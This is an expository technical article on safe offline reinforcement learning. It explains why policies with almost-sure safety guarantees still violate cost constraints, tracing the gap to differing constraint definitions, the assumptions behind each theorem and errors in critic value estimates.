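# Why policies learned by offline reinforcement learning fall short of 100 percent constraint satisfaction

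## What almost-sure safety means and what a feasibility rate counts

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns how to act from the numerical rewards that follow its actions, usually by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent must instead learn a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) using only a fixed log of what an earlier controller did. Safe offline reinforcement learning adds a limit on harm, and some of its methods come with a proof that the learned policy stays within that limit with probability one. When the policy is run, however, some episodes still break the limit. The shortfall looks larger or smaller depending on what one counts, because researchers use "safe" for several different requirements and "feasible" for several different percentages.

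### States, costs and critics

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For safety, researchers add a cost c(s, a) ≥ 0, which is zero on harmless steps and positive on unsafe ones, and a budget d that caps the cost.

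A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Letting it act from a starting state to the end of the task produces one episode, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), with total cost

C(τ) = c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + …

This total is random because the starting state varies, the environment may respond differently to the same action, and the policy may sample its actions. The same policy can therefore complete one episode without a violation and crash in the next.

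Many papers also multiply the cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. Discounting keeps infinite sums finite and makes the proofs easier, but it gives later accidents less weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 200 counts about 13 percent as much as one at step 0. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) states the standard constraint with a discount but scores policies on the undiscounted sum, following the field's usual benchmark, so an episode can pass one test and fail the other.

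The value function V(s) is the expected future cost when the policy starts from state s. (There is one for reward too, and the mathematics is the same.) It obeys the Bellman equation,

V(s) = E[ c(s, a) + γ V(s′) ],

where the expectation runs over the policy's action and the next state. In words, the cost to come from here is the cost of this step plus the discounted cost to come from wherever the step leads. The action value Q(s, a) is the same quantity with the first action fixed at a. In any problem of realistic size nobody can compute these exactly, so a neural network, the critic, estimates them. Training takes logged steps and nudges the estimate of Q(s, a) towards c(s, a) + γ V(s′), in which V(s′) is itself an estimate.

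*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains its cost critic on the worst future moment instead of the sum of future costs. It uses a function h(s) that is at most 0 in safe states and positive in unsafe ones. Under each policy, h reaches some maximum over the rest of the episode, and the value of a state is the smallest such maximum that any policy can achieve. If that value is at most 0, some policy can stay safe from there on. These states make up the feasible region, and no policy can satisfy the constraint from a state outside it. One reason for using h is that total cost never goes below 0, so a critic trained on it must output exactly 0 to indicate no future cost, which a network with approximation error will hardly ever do. Because h can be negative, it leaves room for error on both sides of the threshold. Keswani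 and colleagues, for instance, set h to −1 where the cost is zero and to 25 where it is positive.

The offline dataset is a list of steps (s, a, r, c, s′). Whatever produced them is called the behaviour policy, though it is often a mixture of several controllers, some of them unsafe. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) gives the example of ships in the Singapore Strait, where nobody will let a learning algorithm experiment but the traffic leaves an extensive record of positions, speeds and headings. Such a record holds no direct evidence about actions nobody took, and the learner cannot try them. Most methods therefore keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy.

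### Three constraints on the same cost

The mildest requirement is the expected-cost constraint, which caps the average over episodes:

E[ C(τ) ] ≤ d.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts the field into seven formulations and finds that most offline work uses the one that constrains expected cost. This formulation is attractive because expected cost has the same form as expected reward, so one can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and train an ordinary learning algorithm on the result.

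An almost-sure budget constraint caps each episode instead:

P( C(τ) ≤ d ) = 1.

In probability theory, "almost surely" means "with probability one". *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) argues for this standard on the grounds that a 0.99 probability of landing an aircraft safely may not be good enough, and that a car that keeps to its lane on average can still cause a catastrophe. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about Mars rovers, where one violation can end the mission. In the offline setting, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Real-Time Budget Constraints* (2023) applies the budget to each individual trajectory.

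Strictest is the zero-violation constraint, which allows no unsafe state at any step:

P( c(sₜ, aₜ) = 0 for every t ) = 1.

Zheng and colleagues call this a hard constraint, in contrast to the "soft" constraint on expected cost. In terms of their function h, the hard constraint is h(sₜ) ≤ 0 for every t.

Zero violation implies the almost-sure budget constraint, because an episode with no unsafe steps has a total cost of 0, which fits any budget. The almost-sure constraint implies the expected-cost constraint, because if every episode has a total cost of at most d, the average is also at most d. Neither converse holds, since an episode with five minor violations can stay within a budget of 5, and episodes can average a cost of 5 even when some are far above it.

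All three are equivalent when d = 0. Costs are never negative, so if the expected cost is zero, an episode costs zero with probability 1. Wang and Zhang (2026) use this equivalence in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, where they write their constraint as an expected cost of 0 and interpret it as zero violation along trajectories. For any positive d, the equivalence fails, and the expected-cost constraint can hold even when almost every episode exceeds the budget. For example, if 83 percent of episodes cost 6 and the rest cost 0, the average is 4.98, which satisfies a limit of 5 even though most episodes exceed it.

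A chance constraint falls between a limit on average cost and a guarantee of almost-sure safety. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires the whole trajectory to stay in a safe set with probability at least 1 − δ. A limit on expected cost can imply this constraint if the limit is chosen suitably, but the two are not equivalent. Wachi and colleagues show in their survey that the probability of at least one unsafe step is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. If that expected number is at most 0.01, then at least 99 percent of episodes have no unsafe steps. If the limit is 5 or 10, the inequality gives no useful bound, because a probability can never exceed 1.

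Because costs are never negative, an episode's total cost stays within budget exactly when each step's cost fits within the budget remaining at that step. A limit on the whole episode therefore becomes a limit on every step, provided that the policy receives the remaining budget as an input. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) shows why the policy needs this input, using an example with one state and two actions. Going left earns a reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode. With a damage budget of Δ, the best plan is to go left Δ times and then right. A policy that observes only the state cannot track how many times it has gone left. If it has a positive probability of going left, it also has a positive probability of going left more than Δ times, so the only such policy that satisfies the constraint goes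 right immediately and earns the least reward.

Sootla and colleagues likewise add the remaining budget to the state. Tracking a budget does not by itself determine which constraint a method satisfies. Brahmanage and Kumar also carry a budget from step to step, but in random environments they replace the exact balance with a softer quantity, and their theorem for that case bounds only the expected cost.

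### The feasibility rate

For a policy that somebody has actually trained, the natural thing to ask is how often an episode stays within budget. The feasibility rate is

p = P( C(τ) ≤ d ),

with the probability taken over episodes of that policy. To estimate it, run n episodes, count the k whose total cost is at most d, and report k/n. The feasibility gap is the promised rate minus the achieved one. A theorem of almost-sure safety promises 1, so the gap is 1 − p. Under a chance constraint it would be (1 − δ) − p.

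The estimated feasibility rate is uncertain. Keswani and colleagues evaluate each trained policy on 20 episodes. A policy with a true feasibility rate of 95 percent completes 20 episodes without a violation about 36 percent of the time, so 20 episodes without a violation are weak evidence that the true rate is 100 percent.

If 92 percent of a policy's episodes cost 0 and 8 percent cost 50, its average cost is 0.92 × 0 + 0.08 × 50 = 4. That average is within a limit of 5, but the policy's feasibility rate is 92 percent and its gap is 8 percentage points. Each failed episode costs ten times the limit. The table compares this policy with three other invented ones, all with a limit of 5.

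| Episodes of the policy | Average cost | Average within 5? | Feasibility rate | Episodes with no unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% cost 0, 8% cost 50 | 4 | yes | 92% | 92% |
| every episode costs 4 | 4 | yes | 100% | 0% |
| 17% cost 0, 83% cost 6 | 4.98 | yes | 17% | 17% |
| 99% cost 0, 1% cost 1,000 | 10 | no | 99% | 99% |

The average cost and the feasibility rate can conflict in both directions. The policy in the bottom row has the second-best feasibility rate of the four, but it is the only one that fails on average. Whether it should fail depends on what a cost of 1,000 represents. If it represents a destroyed vehicle, the average reflects a severity that the rate doesn't measure. The last column gives the feasibility rate with a budget of 0, which is the right figure for a method that aims at zero violation. The rate in the second row drops from 100 percent to 0 percent when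 the budget changes from 5 to 0, so a feasibility rate means very little without its budget.

Published results mostly report average cost. The standard benchmark, DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), divides average episode cost by the cost limit and counts a policy as safe if this normalized cost is at most 1. The policy with 8 percent bad episodes scores 0.8, so it counts as safe. Keswani and colleagues train for zero violation at every state, and they point out that the benchmark's criterion constrains average episode cost rather than requiring every state to satisfy the constraint. On one of their simulated driving tasks, the normalized cost is 0.94 with a limit of 5, which is an average cost of about 4.7 per episode. This result passes the benchmark, but some steps must have been unsafe, because otherwise the average would be 0.

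The published spread sometimes shows that violations occurred. Brahmanage and Kumar report a normalized cost of 0.79 ± 2.10 on the navigation task PointButton1, where the limit is 1. Numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.79 cannot have a standard deviation much above 0.41, so some of the values must have exceeded the limit, probably by a lot. The average and spread do not show how many episodes did so.

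### Other percentages with similar names

The terms "feasible" and "within budget" are easy to misread. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) calls a policy "feasible" if its expected cost is at most the threshold. The paper also uses a per-episode test, C(τ) at most the threshold, but to filter the training data, not to judge the policy. In *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), "within budget" means that the mean cost is at most the budget. Both terms are well defined, but neither refers to a feasibility rate in the sense of P(C(τ) ≤ d).

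Two further quantities are percentages, which makes them easier to mistake for the constraint satisfaction rate. One is the share of logged states or actions that the critic accepts. A worst-violation critic accepts an action when its estimate is at most 0, so this share can be computed by running the critic over the log. Wang and Zhang track a similar figure for states, the fraction of held-out states that pass all the thresholds learned so far, and sensibly use it to decide when training has stabilized. But the share is computed from the critic and the log, without running any episodes of the learned policy, so a broken critic that accepted everything would score 100 percent.

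The other is the share of benchmark tasks on which average cost is under the limit. The main result in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision* is that its method satisfies the constraints in 35 of 38 tasks, and *DexDICE* (2026) reports 31 of 38. The first result is 92 percent, the same figure as for the invented policy above, but here it means that three tasks had an average cost over the limit. The invented policy exceeded the limit in 8 of 100 episodes on a task that the benchmark would count as a success. A method could pass all 38 tasks and still exceed the limit in some episodes of every task, so a feasibility rate has to be calculated from the cost of each episode and can't be derived from the share of tasks passed.

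## Write down the guarantee and what it assumes

A feasibility gap is a shortfall from a guarantee, so measuring one requires knowing what the theorem behind the policy guarantees. Under most of these theorems, a policy stays safe if it takes only the actions permitted by an ideal quantity defined for each state and action, such as the smallest future cost that any policy could achieve. The details to write down are what the theorem bounds (a single step, a whole episode or an average over episodes), which quantity it uses, which starting states it covers and how much randomness it allows. Four constructions published between 2019 and 2026 differ on all of these points.

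### Counting down a damage budget

Castellano and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, and a cost of 0 or 1 at each step, which they call damage. They also assume that every episode eventually ends, whatever the policy does. Their constraint caps the total damage at d with probability one. Since a policy has to know how much damage it can still afford, they add the remaining budget b to the state:

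b₀ = d,  bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − cₜ,

where cₜ is the damage at step t. In this enlarged process the only failure is b falling below 0. Castellano and colleagues prove that avoiding this failure is equivalent to satisfying the original constraint, and that a policy which observes only the current state and the remaining budget can earn as much as one that remembers the entire history.

To decide which actions are safe, they define the minimal budget k(s, a). This is the smallest budget with which some policy can take action a in state s and then finish the episode without overspending, with probability one. It satisfies the recursion

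k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ D(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ],

where D is 1 if the step can cause damage and 0 if it cannot. The formula resembles the Bellman equation, but it has a maximum where the Bellman equation has an expectation. A next state with a probability of one in a million counts as much as a certain one.

In the example where going left earns a reward and does one unit of damage, and going right ends the episode, k(right) is 0. Going left can do one unit of damage, and the policy can still go right afterward, so k(left) = 1 + 0 = 1. The policy may therefore go left whenever it has at least one unit of budget. If going left did damage only 60 percent or 0.1 percent of the time, k(left) would still be 1.

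By the theorem, a policy satisfies the constraint if and only if it never takes an action whose minimal budget k(s, a) is greater than the remaining budget. This holds for each individual episode, even in random environments, and doesn't exclude any safe policy. It covers every starting state in which at least one action has a minimal budget of d or less. From any other starting state, no policy can satisfy the constraint.

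Computing k is simple when the possible transitions are known. One sets k to 0 everywhere and applies the recursion until nothing changes. (Starting from 0 matters, because adding the same constant to every k gives another solution of the same equation.) The exact probabilities are irrelevant, since the recursion only uses whether a transition can happen. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, then

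N ≥ (1/μ) ln( 2 |S|² |A| / δ )

samples of each state-action pair are enough to find all of them with probability at least 1 − δ, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With 100 states, 4 actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 1,430 samples for each of 400 pairs, or roughly 570,000 in total.

This calculation assumes a simulator that can be set to any state and action. An offline log has thousands of samples of some state-action pairs and none of others. Even with 1,000 samples of a pair, a transition with a probability of 0.001 is absent about 37 percent of the time. Leaving out a possible next state can lower the maximum in the recursion but never raise it, so k is either correct or too small. Any resulting error is a false-safe error, in which the method classes an unsafe action as safe.

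### An infinite penalty and its finite substitute

Sootla and colleagues track the same kind of budget for continuous states and for costs of any size. Their method, Sauté RL (short for "safety augmented"), doesn't filter actions. It changes the objective instead. The budget follows

bₜ₊₁ = (bₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ,

where the division by γ restates the remaining budget in terms of the next step, at which costs weigh slightly less. The agent minimizes a task cost, which plays the role of a negative reward. Once b drops below 0, the method replaces the task cost with infinity.

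The guarantee holds because a policy with any positive probability of exceeding the safety budget has an infinite expected task cost. A policy with a finite expected task cost therefore exceeds the budget with probability zero, and the best such policy solves the problem with the almost-sure constraint. The theory discounts the safety cost, but Sootla and colleagues set the safety discount to 1 in their experiments, so the budget there applies to the undiscounted total.

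The theorem assumes that an optimal policy with finite cost exists, which requires some policy to stay within budget with probability one. This assumption can fail in ordinary models. For a separate result about value functions, Sootla and colleagues assume that transitions vary continuously, and they give Gaussian noise as an example that qualifies. But Gaussian noise is unbounded. If a strong enough gust could push a drone into a wall from anywhere, and a crash costs more than the budget, every policy has an infinite expected cost and the theorem does not apply.

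A neural network cannot learn from infinite costs, so in practice the method assigns a finite cost n to every step after the budget has run out. Sootla and colleagues prove that the optimal value of this finite problem rises towards that of the infinite one as n grows. This convergence of values doesn't show that the optimal policy for any particular n satisfies the constraint, and in general it may not.

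With a finite n, the optimal policy can still risk exceeding the budget. Suppose n = 200 and the task discount is 0.99. Once the budget runs out, the penalties total at most 200 / (1 − 0.99) = 20,000, so a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it adds at most 0.02 to the expected cost. If taking that chance lowers the ordinary task cost by 0.05, the optimal policy takes it. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that in some settings a large n may not approximate the almost-sure problem well. The finite-n problem also has a solution even when no policy is safe with probability one, so convergence in training is not evidence that such a policy exists.

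The obvious remedy is to raise the penalty n, and Sootla and colleagues tried this on a simulated double pendulum with a budget of 40. They tested six values from 0 to 100,000, with five training runs per value and 100 evaluation episodes per run. Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high safety costs. At 10,000 and 100,000, additional outliers appeared in both the safety cost and the task cost. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems in training, because the ordinary task costs lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty is many thousands of times larger.

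They also describe the differences as small, and the 95th percentile of the safety cost does lie between 39.4 and 39.7 for every n. At least 95 percent of episodes therefore stayed within the budget of 40 at every setting, but the percentiles don't show what happened in the remaining 5 percent, where a claim of almost-sure safety would fail. Average task performance was best at n = 1,000. In practice n is a tuning parameter, and the theorem does not apply at any finite value of it.

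On harder navigation tasks, where the robot observes 46 or 56 variables, a few episodes exceeded the budget. In the training log for one of these tasks, at least 99 percent of episodes had no cost, yet the average cost over all episodes was 0.19. The remaining episodes must therefore have averaged at least 19, against a budget of 20.

### The worst moment instead of the sum

Control engineers have long used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis to compute the set of states from which a controller can avoid danger. The computation scales poorly with the number of state variables, so it is restricted to small problems. *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning* (Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues, 2019) connected the analysis to reinforcement learning, which can find approximate solutions for larger systems. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms add up rewards or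 costs over time, but safety here depends on a minimum or maximum over time, so the algorithms have to be modified. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes this point and extends the approach to tasks in which the agent has to reach a goal as well as avoid danger.

The value Vₕ(s) is the worst future violation under the best policy, and a value of at most 0 marks the feasible region. In a deterministic environment it satisfies

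Vₕ(s) = max{ h(s), min over a of Vₕ(s′) },

since the worst moment is either now or later. Unfortunately, this equation has many wrong solutions too. If C is at least as large as every value of h, then setting Vₕ to C everywhere also satisfies it, and that solution would class every state as unsafe. Fisac and colleagues deal with this by adding a discount. In the notation of Zheng and colleagues, whose method is called FISOR (feasibility-guided safe offline reinforcement learning), the equation becomes

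Qₕ(s, a) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), Vₕ(s′) },

where Vₕ(s′) is the smallest Qₕ(s′, a′) over the available actions. Each application of this formula shrinks the largest difference between any two estimates by at least the factor γ, so repeated application leads to a single solution from any starting guess. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this use of discounting as ad hoc. The solution matches the true worst violation only in the limit as γ approaches 1, and for a smaller γ its sign can be wrong.

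Zheng and colleagues prove that a policy satisfies the zero-violation constraint if it puts all its probability on actions with Qₕ(s, a) ≤ 0, where Qₕ is the true, undiscounted value. If Qₕ(s, a) ≤ 0, the current state is safe and Vₕ(s′) ≤ 0 in the next state, so the next state also has at least one permitted action. The same argument then applies at each later step, unless the policy takes an action with a positive value.

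The theorem covers only starting states in the feasible region. From other states, FISOR trains its policy to make the worst violation as small as possible. When Zheng and colleagues removed this training, the normalized cost on CarButton1, a simulated driving task, rose from 0.26 to 4.61. If the theorem's conditions had held exactly and every episode had begun in the feasible region, the training would have been useless, because the policy would never have visited an infeasible state. Some episodes must therefore have started in states that the critic classes as infeasible, or entered them later.

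Randomness is a further difficulty. The step-by-step argument considers a single next state s′, but in a random environment there may be several, and the value has to be defined using either the worst one or the average. Zheng and colleagues define the value as a maximum over time and don't specify how to treat random transitions. Their training procedure uses the average by default, because the average is the prediction that minimizes its squared error.

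Averaging can turn a risky action into a permitted one. Suppose h is −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones, and an action leads to an unsafe state 3 percent of the time and otherwise to a state from which the agent can stay safe. Leaving the discount aside, its average value is

0.97 × (−1) + 0.03 × 25 = −0.22,

which is below 0, so a perfectly trained critic permits it. With these values of h, the critic permits any such action whose chance of disaster is at most 1 in 26, or about 3.8 percent. The maximum that Castellano and colleagues use would reject it.

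The risk also accumulates. The critic's estimate assumes the safest possible behaviour after the current action, so if a safe alternative is always available, the estimate allows the same risk again at the next step. A policy that takes a 3 percent risk ten times in an episode has a feasibility rate of 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent, even with no estimation error.

### A budget for expected future cost

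Brahmanage and Kumar apply the idea of a feasible region to cumulative costs. Their method is called BCRL, for budget-conditioned reachability reinforcement learning. Let Qₘ(s, a) be the smallest expected discounted cost that any policy can achieve after taking action a in state s, and let Vₘ(s) be the smallest Qₘ(s, a) over all actions. The theory keeps an action only if its minimum future cost fits the remaining budget:

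Qₘ(s, a) ≤ b.

If Vₘ(s) ≤ b, at least one action passes this test, namely the one with the lowest Qₘ. Neither Qₘ nor Vₘ depends on the reward, so we can estimate both before training the policy. We still have to decide how b should change from one step to the next.

In a deterministic environment the exact budget works. It follows the same rule as in Sauté RL, b′ = (b − c) / γ. Because there is only one possible next state, Qₘ(s, a) = c + γVₘ(s′). If the action passed the test, then c + γVₘ(s′) ≤ b, and rearranging gives

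Vₘ(s′) ≤ (b − c) / γ = b′.

The new state therefore fits the new budget, so it also has a permitted action, and the same argument applies at the next step. The budget never becomes negative, so the discounted cost of the episode never exceeds the starting budget d. In a deterministic environment, this guarantee holds for every episode whose starting state satisfies Vₘ(s₀) ≤ d. Brahmanage and Kumar also prove the converse, that every deterministic policy which satisfies the constraint passes the test at every step.

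In a random environment, Qₘ(s, a) depends on the next state only through the average of Vₘ(s′), and the actual next state may be much worse than the average. Suppose the budget is 5 and an action has no immediate cost. With probability 0.9 it leads to a good state, from which the policy can finish at no cost. With probability 0.1 it leads to a bad state, from which even the best policy incurs a cost of 40. Ignoring the discount, Qₘ = 0.1 × 40 = 4, which is within the budget, so the action passes.

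After this step the exact budget is still 5 in both cases. In the bad state no action passes the test, and the lowest cost the policy can incur is 40. In the good state the policy can use all 5 on whatever earns the most reward. The expected cost can then reach 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 40 = 8.5, so tracking the budget exactly can violate even the limit on the average cost.

Brahmanage and Kumar repair this with what they call soft budget tracking:

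b′ = Vₘ(s′) + (b − Qₘ(s, a)) / γ.

Here the new budget is whatever the new state requires, plus the slack left over from the previous test. The slack in the example is 5 − 4 = 1, so the budget becomes 1 in the good state and 41 in the bad one, and both states now have a permitted action. The average budget is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 41 = 5, which is what the exact rule would have left. The average of b′ over the possible next states always equals (b − c) / γ. Brahmanage and Kumar use this to derive their Theorem 3.8, which bounds the expected discounted cost by d.

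The theorem holds in the example, yet the feasibility rate is no higher than 90 percent. One episode in ten reaches the bad state and incurs a cost of at least 40 against a limit of 5, even though the value functions are exact and the policy takes only permitted actions. The soft budget rises from 5 to 41 in the bad state, so it no longer shows how much more cost the episode can incur without exceeding the limit. An engineer could not use it to stop episodes that have run out of budget.

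Each starting state likewise receives a budget of Vₘ(s₀) plus the difference between d and the average of Vₘ over all starting states. The theorem only requires this average to be at most d. If half of all episodes start where the minimum expected cost is 0 and half where it is 8, the average is 4, so a limit of 5 is allowed and the starting budgets are 1 and 9. If every episode from the harder starting states costs at least 8, and not just 8 on average, all of those episodes exceed the limit and the feasibility rate is at most 50 percent. The guarantee also depends on the mix of starting states. If the harder ones made up three quarters of the episodes after deployment, the average minimum cost would be 6, and no policy could meet the limit of 5 even on average.

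Brahmanage and Kumar checked the theory on a small grid world with known transition probabilities, where linear programming gives the best possible policy. BCRL satisfied the limit on expected cost at every level of movement noise where any policy could. It earned slightly less reward than the optimum when movement was noisy and approached the optimum as the noise decreased. This is good evidence for the theorem as stated, which concerns average cost.

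Castellano and colleagues give an even simpler example of a policy that meets an average constraint but often exceeds the limit. In their example with left and right, the best policy under a limit of 5 on expected damage goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. It exceeds five units of damage whenever it goes left six times in a row, which happens in (5/6)⁶, or about 33 percent, of episodes. Its feasibility rate is therefore about 67 percent, even though the environment is deterministic and the example involves no estimation. The policy that counts down its budget stays within the limit in every episode, doing exactly five units of damage, and earns the same expected reward.

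### What has to be exact

All four constructions require the true value function (for Castellano and colleagues, the minimal budget), and none of the theorems allows for error in estimating it. The constructions that permit or reject actions also require a policy that never takes a rejected action, and trained policies don't always meet this condition. BCRL trains its policy on logged actions, paired with budgets large enough to permit them, and relies on the policy to stay close to those examples. Brahmanage and Kumar found in their experiments that they needed no extra penalty, but this finding isn't part of the proof. FISOR draws 16 candidate actions and executes the one with the lowest Qₕ, even if that value is positive.

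| Construction | What the theorem guarantees | What has to be exact | Starting states covered | Randomness allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage budget | Each episode's total damage is at most d, with probability one | Minimal budget k(s, a), which requires every possible transition | Those where some action has k(s, a) ≤ d | Any, if the worst case fits the budget |
| Sauté RL, infinite penalty | Each episode's discounted cost is at most d, with probability one | Optimal value under an infinite penalty | Those from which some policy stays within budget with probability one | Any, if such a policy exists |
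| Sauté RL, finite n | Optimal values approach those of the infinite penalty as n grows; no bound on violations at a given n | Optimal value for that n | All | Any with continuous transitions |
| Reachability (FISOR) | No unsafe state at any step | Undiscounted worst violation Qₕ(s, a) | The feasible region | None, unless the value uses the worst possible next state |
| BCRL, exact budget | Each episode's discounted cost is at most d | Minimum future cost Qₘ(s, a) | Those with Vₘ(s₀) ≤ d | None in the environment |
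| BCRL, soft budget | The expected discounted cost is at most d | Qₘ(s, a), Vₘ(s) and the average of Vₘ over starting states | The whole mix of starting states, if its average Vₘ is at most d | Any |

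## How errors in value estimates become violations

The guarantees described so far require exact value functions. With a trained critic, an action that passes the safety test may be less safe than the critic predicts, so the step-by-step proof no longer holds. The risk of a violation depends on the size and direction of the error and on how the policy chooses among the actions that pass.

### From a wrong estimate to an overspent budget

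Suppose the critic's estimate Q̂(s, a) is within ε of the true minimum future cost Qₘ(s, a) for every state and action. If the policy accepts an action when Q̂(s, a) ≤ b, where b is the remaining budget, an accepted action can have a true cost of up to b + ε. For a worst-violation critic, whose threshold is 0, an accepted action can have a true value of up to ε, and any positive value means an unsafe state lies ahead. Lowering the threshold by a safety margin of ε would exclude such actions, but in practice nobody knows ε.

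In a deterministic environment with an exactly tracked budget, Qₘ(s, a) = c + γVₘ(s′). Passing the test now ensures only that c + γVₘ(s′) ≤ b + ε, and rearranging gives

Vₘ(s′) ≤ (b − c) / γ + ε/γ = b′ + ε/γ.

The error adds the term ε/γ, so the lowest achievable cost from the next state may exceed its budget b′ by up to that amount. If it does, every action there has a true cost above b′, and the theorem no longer applies to the rest of the episode.

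The violation can still be small. If the critic wrongly accepts an action in the new state too, the policy continues and the errors don't add up, because the budget update uses the cost actually incurred, so each test starts from a correct budget. If the critic accepts an action at every step until the episode ends, the last action exceeds its budget by at most ε, so the discounted cost of the whole episode exceeds d by at most ε.

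Things can go much worse when the critic rejects every action. The policy still has to do something, and the usual fallback is the action with the lowest estimated cost. Call this action â, and let a* be the one that is truly cheapest. Then

Qₘ(s, â) ≤ Q̂(s, â) + ε ≤ Q̂(s, a*) + ε ≤ Qₘ(s, a*) + 2ε.

A single choice of this kind costs at most 2ε more than the best one, provided the policy acts perfectly afterwards. But it makes the same kind of choice at the next step, which can add another 2ε, discounted once, and so on. The total extra cost is at most

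2ε + 2εγ + 2εγ² + … = 2ε / (1 − γ).

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this allows an extra cost of 20, when the benchmark limits are typically 5 or 10.

A small example reaches this bound. It has one state and two actions, with costs of 0 and 0.2, that both lead back to the same state. Their true minimum future costs are also 0 and 0.2, because the policy could switch to the zero-cost action after one step. If the critic estimates 0.1 for both, its error is only 0.1 for each, but the actions look equally good. A policy that always chooses the action with cost 0.2 then incurs a total cost of 20 with discounting, or 200 without it over 1,000 steps.

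The figure of 20 is an upper bound rather than a forecast, because real critics aren't wrong in the worst possible way in every state. Still, lowering the bound to 1 at the same discount factor would require an error of at most 0.005 in every state.

A worst-violation critic can tolerate larger errors. If h is −1 in safe states and 25 in unsafe ones, the undiscounted value in a deterministic environment is always either −1 or 25, so any error smaller than 1 leaves the sign correct. Discounting removes much of this protection, as the calculation at the end of the section shows.

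### Rare mistakes in long episodes

If each step has a probability p of causing a violation, regardless of what happened in earlier steps, an episode of n steps has no violations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.0001 and n = 1,000, this is 90.5 percent.

| Chance of a violation per step | Safe episodes, 100 steps | Safe episodes, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% |
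| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% |

In practice, mistakes tend to cluster. If they all happen at one difficult junction, several may fall in the same episode, so fewer episodes fail than if the mistakes were spread out. The inequality from the survey by Wachi and colleagues applies however the mistakes are distributed, so with an average of 0.1 violations per episode, as in the example, at least 90 percent of episodes stay safe.

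The critic's accuracy on logged actions is therefore a poor predictor of the feasibility rate, and the way policies choose actions makes it even less reliable. Keswani and colleagues generate several candidate actions, keep those that the critic classes as safe and execute the one with the highest estimated reward. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule, in which an action qualifies if its predicted cost fits a cost target. *Model-Based Diffusion Sampling for Predictive Control in Offline Decision Making* (Balim, Li and Du, 2026) filters whole planned trajectories by comparing their predicted cost with the remaining budget, then picks the one with the highest predicted return.

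Unsafe actions often earn more reward, for instance by cutting a corner, so if one passes the filter, the policy tends to choose it. Suppose 8 of 16 candidate actions are unsafe, each unsafe one has a 2 percent chance of passing, and the unsafe ones earn the most reward. If the errors are independent, the policy takes an unsafe action in 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 percent, of its decisions. With 64 candidates, half of them unsafe, it does so in about 48 percent.

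Adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one is safe, which can only help if the critic is perfect, but with an imperfect critic it also creates more opportunities for a false-safe error. Hu and colleagues describe this tradeoff in their own method, where a larger set of candidates widens the search but increases exposure to noisy estimates. Keswani and colleagues write that filtering "reduces, but does not eliminate" violations.

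### Why underestimating cost is the worse error

If the critic underestimates the cost of an unsafe action, the policy may take it, and a high reward makes this more likely. The opposite error, overestimating the cost of a safe action, makes the policy reject that action, which only loses some reward when another safe action passes. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) point out in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* that the usual training objective favours overestimated reward and underestimated cost, and both errors make the same risky actions more attractive.

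Methods that subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward often adjust the multiple during training, raising it while the estimated cost is above the limit and lowering it while the estimate is below. Underestimating the cost therefore also weakens the penalty.

Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that underestimated cost encourages an agent to explore dangerous states, while overestimated cost keeps it away. An online agent that enters a dangerous state records the real cost, so its estimate can rise. An offline learner doesn't get this feedback during training, so its underestimate can persist until deployment.

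Even online, the correction is often too slow. *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization* (Sikchi, Zhou and Held, 2021) reports how many of the policies produced during training exceeded the limit on average cost. On the navigation task PointGoal1, the share was 79 and 78 percent for two earlier methods whose theory keeps each update within the limit. It was 4 percent for the paper's own method, which penalizes updates that come close to the limit. The comparison can't separate the effect of critic error from that of the other approximations in these methods.

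Gao and colleagues later tested two established online methods by comparing the critic's cost estimates for various states with the average discounted cost over 1,000 episodes of the current policy. The estimates were consistently too low across several environments. This is good evidence that the bias exists in practice, although offline critics often use different training rules and could behave differently.

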